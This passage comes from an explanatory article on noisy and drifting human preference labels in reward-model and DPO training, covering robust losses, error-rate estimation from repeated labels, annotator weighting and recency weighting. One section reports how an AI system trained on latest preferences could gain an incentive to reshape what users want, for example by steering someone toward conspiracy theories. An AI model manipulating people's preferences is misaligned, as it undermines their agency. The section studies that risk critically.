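The correction removes the bias, but it can't recover the information lost to errors. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, training on labels with error rate *e* takes roughly 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels as training on clean ones. In the true-and-error model, (1 − 2*e*)² = 1 − 2*d_w*, so this factor can be calculated from the within-session reversal rate, *d_w*. With 10% reversals the factor is 1.25, so the errors do about as much harm as losing a fifth of the labels. With a 40% error rate it is 25.

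In practice, if each query has only one label, a sufficiently flexible model can also keep lowering the robust loss forever by widening the gap between the scores. Under the ordinary loss, a label stops pushing the scores apart once the model fits it well. Under the robust loss, the push never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), because a wider gap keeps increasing the ℓ_B that the formula subtracts. Chowdhury and colleagues' proofs avoid this unlimited widening by limiting the size of the model's parameters.

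They tested the loss by training a language model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of labels at random. Training on clean labels gave a sentiment score of 0.99. On the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, smoothing lowered this to 0.83, and the robust loss raised it to 0.99. With a separate reward model, ordinary training scored 0.78, smoothing raised this to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

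Their theory assumes the developer knows the error rate. They didn't know the rate for real human labels on chatbot responses, so they tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and kept 10% because it gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the robust loss then improved the win rate over the starting model by 51 points, compared with 46 for ordinary DPO and 39 for smoothing.

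This is encouraging, but tuning finds the value that trains the best model, which may differ from the annotators' error rate. The held-out labels also contain errors, and 10% was the lowest value tried apart from no correction.

### Using an error rate from replicates

Within-session replicates could supply the missing number. Substituting the within-session reversal rate into the robust loss gives

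$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{k+1}{2}\,\ell_A - \frac{k-1}{2}\,\ell_B, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2d_w}}$$

At the running example's error rate of 5.3%, the loss for an A label is 1.059ℓ_A − 0.059ℓ_B. A developer who also counted between-session reversals as error would use a rate of 10% and a loss of 1.125ℓ_A − 0.125ℓ_B, subtracting more than twice as much of ℓ_B.

The table shows the gap a model would learn from many labels of one query, collected over many sessions. The annotator's true error rate is 5.3%.

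| Sessions in which she truly prefers A | No correction | ε = 5.3% (correct) | ε = 10% (overcorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.62 |
| 90% | 1.80 | 2.20 | 2.89 |
| 97% | 2.45 | 3.48 | No finite gap |

When the annotator prefers A in 80% or more of sessions, overcorrecting does more damage than not correcting. In the 90% row, she sincerely prefers B in 10% of sessions, but the overcorrected model learns a probability of only 5.3% for B, because the correction treats nearly half of her sincere B preferences as errors. Once she prefers A in more than about 95% of sessions, the overcorrected loss assumes more errors than there are B labels, so an infinite gap minimizes it.

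Overcorrecting doesn't change which response scores higher, but it changes the result of reinforcement learning. In the 90% row, with a penalty strength β of 1, training would ideally multiply the original odds of producing A instead of B by 9. It would multiply them by 6 without a correction and by 18 with the overcorrected loss.

A modest study could tell the two error rates apart. With 1,000 independent within-session pairs and 100 reversals, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 4.2% to 6.3%. The interval would be somewhat wider if each annotator contributed several pairs.

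A more serious problem is that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for some reversals, while the robust loss is designed for errors beyond those. If an annotator makes no slips but independently picks A with probability 90% each time, because A is moderately better, she will reverse 18% of her labels when she repeats comparisons within a session. Treating these reversals as slips gives an error rate of 10%, and correcting for it raises her 90% to 100%, which turns a moderate preference into an absolute one.

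Within-session reversals give the right correction only if the remaining variation in preferences lasts for a whole session or comes from differences between people. A more cautious developer could estimate the error rate from clear queries, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts very few reversals. If annotators reverse 2% of those labels, the error rate is about 1% and the correction is close to zero. But this estimate would miss errors that happen mainly on hard queries, such as misreading a long response.

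### Error rates that depend on the query

Xu and colleagues use their query-dependent error rates in a training method called FA-DPO. The method first trains the model that predicts these rates, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model. In one test with 20% of labels flipped, this initial phase raised accuracy from 85% to 99%.

FA-DPO reduces the influence of labels that the model finds implausible. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, that label's usual push on the scores is multiplied by

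$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x}$$

With an estimated error rate of 10%, a label keeps 88% of its influence if the model gives it a probability of 90%, but only 7% if the model gives it a probability of 1%. At an estimated error rate of 50%, the label has no effect, and above 50% the method treats it as evidence for the other response.

Xu and colleagues tested this with simulated errors. They generated a flip probability for each query from its features and flipped the labels where this exceeded 80%, adjusting the simulation to flip the desired share of labels. With 40% of labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO picked the better response in 79% of clean test comparisons. Accuracy was 65% with ordinary DPO, 66% with smoothing and 64% with the robust loss.

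The simulation strongly favors FA-DPO, because the flips follow a pattern that its error model can learn. In these tests the error model used only the lengths of the responses, and its predictions still correlated at 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. Human errors may be much less predictable. On one of the datasets without added flips, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 68% with ordinary DPO to 73% with FA-DPO, but its win rate did not improve.

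Repeated labels could make such a method more trustworthy. A developer could fit an error model to within-session reversals without first needing an accurate reward model. The developer could also check whether long responses cause more errors or whether annotators have consistent preferences about length that the reward model fails to predict.

### Inferring which labels are wrong

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, treat the correct label as unknown and estimate it during training. Their method, later presented at a 2026 conference as *RE-PO*, assumes that a shared "collective preference" exists and that annotator *k* reports it correctly with probability η_k. It uses expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between two steps:

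1. *Estimate the labels.* Using the current model's probability *p* for the recorded label, calculate the probability *w* that the label is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k+(1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

2. *Update the model and the reliabilities.* Train the model with weight *w* on the recorded label and 1 − *w* on the opposite one. Then move η_k toward the average *w* of the annotator's labels.

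If the annotator's reliability is 90% and the model is undecided about a query, the probability *w* that her label is correct is 90%. If the model gives her label a probability of only 10%, *w* drops to 50%, and at 1% to 8%. With DPO's loss and the same error rate, each small training step changes the scores exactly as FA-DPO would, but this method estimates error rates for annotators, while FA-DPO estimates them for queries.

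Cao and colleagues compared several methods on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with reference responses. They added no noise to the training data for this test. The table gives win rates adjusted for response length. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) introduced Hölder-DPO, which limits the influence of extreme outliers without needing an error rate.

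| Training method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| Label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
| Expectation-maximization | 35.5% | 44.1% |

Robust DPO did worse than making no correction. This may be partly because it tends to keep widening the gaps, or because ε was poorly chosen.

The seven-point gain for Mistral depends on starting with an estimated reliability of 90%. Starting from 99%, 75% or 55% gave win rates of about 31%, less than three points better than ordinary DPO. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true one from any starting point, but only if the model already predicts the collective preference accurately and each update uses all the data.

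The datasets in the table don't identify annotators, so the method estimated a single reliability for all the labels. In a test on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, it estimated a reliability for each annotator and improved the two models' win rates by three and four points. Cao and colleagues also treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth, added synthetic errors to copies of a dataset, and found that the estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities.

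None of these tests shows that a low reliability means frequent errors. The method measures how well a person's labels match what the model has learned from all annotators, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it treats sincere disagreement as noise. Repeated labels would help distinguish error from disagreement. If an annotator with an estimated reliability of 70% made errors on the other 30% of labels, she would reverse 42% of her labels when repeating the same comparisons within a session. If she reverses only 5%, her error rate is under 3%, and her low reliability mostly reflects disagreement with the majority.

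Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, use distributionally robust optimization, which doesn't try to identify wrong labels but trains a model to do well on the worst-case dataset within some distance of the recorded one. This may protect against several kinds of noise, but it doesn't distinguish an error from a changed preference either.

### Weighting and filtering annotators

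A developer could also give less weight to people who contradict themselves, instead of changing the loss. *RobotEQ 3.0* does this when evaluating AI models, not when training them. It measures how well a model predicts each of ten participants' choices, then averages the results, giving more weight to participants who answered the 20 repeated scenarios more consistently.

The weights make little difference. For the best-performing model, the ten participants' scores average 74.4 unweighted and 74.8 weighted. The small increase suggests that consistent participants were slightly easier to predict, as in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues.

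Twenty repeats are too few to rank people reliably. Someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run could easily do so on as few as 13 or as many as 19 of the 20. Participants in *RobotEQ 3.0* could also select several of five actions, so those who liked many had more ways to answer slightly differently the second time.

With more repeats, the weights would be more precise but could still penalize the wrong people. Two annotators might both make errors on 5% of labels, but one never changes her preferences and the other changes 20% of them between sessions. Within a session, both would agree with themselves about 90% of the time. Between sessions, the first still would, but the second would agree with herself only 74% of the time. A developer who required 80% agreement between sessions would exclude the second annotator, although her labels reported her preferences as accurately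 as the first annotator's did.

Weighting annotators by overall consistency can also penalize those who get harder queries. If everyone reverses 2% of labels on clear queries and 20% on contested ones, an annotator whose queries are 80% contested will reverse 16.4% of her labels, while one whose queries are 80% clear will reverse 5.6%. The weighting would favor the second annotator because her queries are easier. If annotators choose their own tasks, or specialize in medicine or code, it would also shift the training data away from difficult subjects.

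A fairer rule would compare within-session reversals on the same kinds of queries. Even then, reducing an annotator's weight usually makes more sense than removing her. A label from an annotator with a 15% error rate is worth about 60% as much as one from an annotator with a 5% error rate, based on the factor of 1/(1 − 2*e*)², so discarding it would waste most of what the developer paid for.

Filtering comparisons instead of annotators has better experimental support. Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose scores were close. This didn't help with random noise, because close and clear pairs were equally likely to have wrong labels. It consistently raised win rates under stochastic and Gaussian noise, even though a suitable threshold removed more than half the data. But they identified close pairs using the true scores, which a developer doesn't have. Close pairs may also be the ones a model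 most needs to learn people's tastes.

Removing annotators can change what a model learns even when nobody knows whether their labels were wrong, as with the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues filtered. So developers should check whose views a filter removes, as well as whether the remaining labels are more consistent.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares reward models trained with and without error rates estimated from repeated labels. The case for using these rates rests on the mathematics and on experiments with artificial errors.

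A direct test would train several reward models on the same human comparisons. One would use no correction, one a tuned error rate, one the error rate estimated within sessions, and one the inflated estimate that also counts reversals between sessions as error. Since repeated labels cost money, the first two models should also get an equal number of extra labels on new queries. Otherwise the test could show that repeated labels help without showing that they are worth their price.

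The test labels will also contain errors, which makes every model look less accurate than it is. If a model matches 75% of test labels and the labels have an independent error rate of 5.3%, it matches about 78% of true preferences. Dropping every test query on which annotators reversed themselves would be a poor substitute for this adjustment, because it would remove many of the hardest queries.

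The average benefit may be small. At an error rate of 5.3%, clean labels would carry only about 25% more information than noisy ones, and the correction removes bias without recovering that information. Replicates seem more likely to help where error rates differ widely between kinds of queries, since a single tuned error rate can't fit them all.

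## If a preference has changed, which version should the reward model learn?

After correcting for annotator error, a developer still has to handle preferences that really changed. Suppose an annotator compares detailed answers with brief ones in ten weekly sessions, labeling some comparisons more than once in each session. She prefers the detailed answers in the first seven sessions and the brief ones in the last three, and she rarely reverses a label within a session. Both sets of labels accurately reflect what she wanted at the time, but a reward model that takes only the prompt and the response as input can give each answer only one score.

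### Five possible targets

The developer could train on her latest preference, which is the best guess about what she will want next week if the change lasts. Some tests of personalized assistants also use the latest preference. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose preferences change after events such as becoming a chief executive, and counts a model's answer as correct only if it fits the user's current preference. *EvoArena* (2026) includes a similar test.

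To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences before a planned life event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change may be error, since the comparison uses only one rating before the event and one after.

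The latest preference can also be a worse guide than the earlier one. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features. They suggest following such a change if it came from reflection, but perhaps not if it came from fatigue. If our annotator was just tired of reading long answers, a model trained on her latest labels would suit a tired annotator better than a user with a single question.

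Sometimes there is a good reason to stay with the earlier preference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. Our annotator might likewise have decided in the first week to read detailed answers, even tedious ones, because she wanted to learn the subject. Without such a commitment, there is no special reason to favor her early labels, which she may have given before she noticed how much of a long answer is padding.

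Averaging all ten sessions avoids choosing between her old preference and her new one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to them learns that she picks detailed answers 70% of the time, which corresponds to a score lead of about 0.85. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that this can be defensible if her choices vary with context for legitimate reasons. But if her preference has changed permanently, the 70% figure is wrong for both the old preference and the new one. The model would also adapt slowly, because she would have to prefer brief answers for another five weeks before it ranked them first.

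Perhaps she labeled at a desk for seven weeks and then on her phone. She may prefer detailed answers at her desk and short ones on her phone, and a reward model that also receives the device as input could learn both preferences. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember their users, also treats the situation as determining whether a preference applies. Each test pairs a situation where the assistant should follow a remembered preference with one where it should ignore it, although the preference stays the same.

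Conditioning on context works only if the developer recorded the right context, and with only ten sessions, it is easy to find a false explanation. Anything that changed once, after week seven, would fit the annotator's labels perfectly, even the weather or her office chair. Asking her to alternate between labeling at her desk and on her phone would be a much better test.

Finally, the developer could show the annotator some of her early and late labels and ask which preference she endorses on reflection. She might say that she was tired, or that she now finds long answers unhelpful. Stating the change plainly also helps AI models. When Li and colleagues added one sentence to a simulated user's conversations that stated the change, the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra rose by 22 percentage points and that of Gemini 4 Argon by 11.

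On reflection, people may say they prefer long answers because they would like to be someone who reads them, but then skip them. What they say may also depend on their mood or the wording of the question, so researchers should repeat that question too.

### Drift or switching?

Which version the reward model should learn depends partly on whether the annotator's preference has changed for good or switches back and forth. Two sessions can't distinguish these cases, because in both she may prefer A in the first session and B in the second. With three sessions, the patterns AAB and ABB fit a single lasting change, while ABA and BAB require her to return to an earlier preference.

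If she draws her preference afresh for each session and picks A with probability *q*, the probability of a return is

$$P(ABA)+P(BAB) = q^2(1-q)+q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q)$$

The probability of any change across the three sessions is 3*q*(1 − *q*), so a third of the sequences that contain a change should be returns, whatever the value of *q*. If each preference changes at most once, none of these sequences should be returns.

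Labeling errors can make a preference appear to change and then change back. At the running example's error rate of 5.3%, with one label per session, this false return would appear on 5% of the queries where her preference never changed. With two copies of each query per session, a false return in which both copies agree in every session would appear on only about 0.2% of those queries.

Longer studies can also compare change rates at different gaps. The table assumes that 10% of preferences differ between neighboring sessions.

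| How preferences change | Sessions 1 and 2 | Sessions 1 and 3 | Sessions 1 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most once, permanently | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% chance of switching each time, in either direction | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| Drawn afresh for each session | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Three sessions easily separate the last row from the others, but it takes more to distinguish occasional switching from permanent change.

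The order of our annotator's sessions is strong evidence that her preference isn't drawn afresh each session. Only one of the 120 ways to place three brief-answer sessions among ten puts them all at the end. But she may have long phases, such as a busy month every quarter, and no number of past sessions can prove that she won't switch back.

Research on personality gives some reason to expect switching. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) draws on latent state-trait theory, which divides behavior into a stable trait, a state that depends on the situation, and measurement error. According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), that study found 72% to 74% of the variation in Reddit users' traits was within the same person. This is weak evidence about annotators because the figure includes measurement noise and comes from Reddit posts, not preference labels.

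### Giving recent labels more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, developed a version of DPO for preferences that drift. Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO) starts from a Bradley-Terry model whose scores can change over time, and aims to learn the scores at the present time step, *T*. It multiplies the ordinary loss ℓ for each label by a weight that shrinks with the label's age:

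$$L = \sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ell_i$$

Here *t* is the time step at which the annotator gave the label, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, the newest labels have a weight of 1 and labels 14 steps older have about half that. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. Based on their theory, Son and colleagues recommend a lower γ when preferences can drift further, but the theory assumes that the developer knows a limit on the total drift.

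The experiments tested the method on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with simulated drift over 100 time steps. In one dataset, the labels moved gradually from survey opinions in the United States to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. In others, one reward model supplied the early labels and a different one supplied the late labels. The trained model was scored on how often it ranked the currently preferred response first.

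NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points when most preferences changed abruptly near the end of the data. The advantage was around 10 points when preferences changed gradually, and the two methods performed about equally well when preferences didn't change. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could learn the change, made little difference.

These results show that the weighting works when old labels are out of date, but not how well it would work on human annotators, whose drift a developer would have to discover. For one dataset, Son and colleagues set γ using the date of the change, which they knew because they had created the change themselves. A less demanding simulation gave good results over a wide range of γ. None of the simulated preferences changed back.

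For our annotator, the ranking depends heavily on γ. If each weekly session is one time step with the same number of labels, a γ of 0.95 gives the three brief-answer sessions 36% of the total weight, so detailed answers still rank first. With a γ of 0.7, those sessions get 68%, and brief answers rank first.

Now suppose her preference varied independently from week to week, with a constant 70% chance of favoring detail. Labels from week two would be as informative about next week as labels from week ten. Weighting the sessions with a γ of 0.7 would make all ten about as informative as five equally weighted ones. The estimate would also depend on which weeks she happened to prefer brief answers. Their weighted share would be 15% if she preferred them in weeks 1, 4 and 7, but 40% if she preferred them in weeks 2, 6 and 10.

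If preferences switch back and forth, a developer should keep the old labels at full weight and look for a context that predicts the switches. The context has to recur, as phone use or a busy month does, so a date won't work.

### When the AI system causes the change

Our annotator may have come to prefer brief answers because an AI system kept giving them to her. Carroll and colleagues model this possibility as a sequential decision problem in which the AI system's actions can change the preferences we use to evaluate it.

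In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. He values the exposure at −100 beforehand and +100 afterwards. If we score each step by the preference Bob has at that step, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, converting him gives the highest total score. Scoring every step by his final preference is even worse, because the first exposure then scores +100 too.

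Always following the latest preference can also give a system an incentive to change what people prefer. Suppose brief answers are easier to get right, and people who receive them for a month come to like them. A system that maximizes long-run approval would benefit from encouraging this taste, and each round of retraining on the latest labels would reinforce it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that researchers have long studied such feedback loops in recommender systems. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that measuring only how well a system satisfies expressed preferences can't show whether it respects people's agency or has succeeded in shaping what they want.

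Following the earliest preference does not solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects his labels, the system will act to keep him one. Serving an early preference can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Maximizing his initial preference means pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

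Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one lets a system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. It would keep the system from acting for Bob, because his two versions agree only on inaction. Answer length is an easier case, since our annotator might be happy with a short answer she can expand, both before and after her change.

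The examples prove that these incentives can exist, but they don't measure how common or strong they are in practice. The danger seems small when annotators label a fixed set of responses once, because later training can't change the preferences they have already expressed. It is greater when the same people label the outputs of successive models, or when the labels come from regular users.

Repeated labels can show that an annotator's preferences changed, but not that an AI system caused the change. An experiment could test for this cause by having some annotators use an assistant that gives brief answers between sessions, having others use one that gives detailed answers, and comparing how often each group's preferences change.

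### What the annotator is there to do

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, meaning their choices bind the developer because of whom they represent, not because they are likely to be correct.

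Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension, because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The same change of preference calls for a different response in each role:

| Role | What the annotator's change may mean | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | She has moved toward or away from the designers' view | Keep the labels that match what the designers want |
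| Evidence about facts | She has learned something or become less careful | Keep the better-informed labels |
| Evidence about a community | One member's view has changed | Update the estimated share, ideally with a new sample |
| Authority | A representative has revised her vote | Count the revision under rules set in advance |

If she is labeling which answer is more accurate, the correct label did not change in week eight, because the facts stayed the same. Her later labels deserve more weight if she had found mistakes in the detailed answers, and less if she had stopped checking them. Neither her latest preference nor the average is always the right one for the reward model to learn.

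Under the authority model, the developer can't discard an annotator's new preference just because the old one was more convenient. But Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority. The authority belongs to a random or representative group that the developer has agreed to follow, so one annotator's change of preference changes one vote and may not change the result.

Errors within a session are faults in all three roles, because a misclick doesn't reflect the designers' judgment, provide evidence, or express a decision. Developers can therefore agree on correcting these errors even if they disagree about what to do with changed preferences.

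Coyne recommends choosing a role separately for each quality the developer wants to train. He treats factual accuracy as a matter of evidence and political controversy as a matter for authority. He leaves style mainly to the designers because he thinks there is no correct tone and the company has a stake in how its product sounds. By that reasoning, our annotator's shift to brief answers is mostly a hint about what customers want. A developer who follows this advice needs to ask about length and accuracy separately, because a single choice between two answers combines the two.

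The argument for leaving style to the designers is weaker for a personal assistant, because the annotator is also the user. She has a claim to decide how long its answers should be, since she has to read them. None of the three roles quite describes an annotator who is choosing for herself.

### What choice data can settle

With enough sessions, repeated labels can show how often an annotator's preferences changed, whether they changed back, and whether the changes followed a recorded context. As Keswani and colleagues point out, the labels can't show why the preferences changed, so researchers also need to ask the annotator for her reasons or run an experiment. Even with a complete explanation, they would still have to decide whose wishes the system should serve, and whether it should serve a passing wish over a lasting commitment.

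We can't decide this by measuring accuracy on held-out labels either, because the choice of test labels already favors one answer. A model that always ranks detailed answers first would match 70% of our annotator's labels from randomly chosen weeks, but none from the last three weeks. A model that always ranks brief answers first would match 30% of the labels from randomly chosen weeks and all of those from the last three. Son and colleagues tested only on present preferences, which is appropriate if the model is meant to serve those preferences.

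Suppose two developers have this annotator's ten weeks of labels, and one is building a phone assistant while the other is building a tutoring program. The phone assistant could reasonably follow her latest preference, while the tutoring program could reasonably keep giving detailed answers if she had enrolled to learn the subject and still endorsed that goal. More labels would not resolve this difference, because the developers already agree about what she preferred each week.
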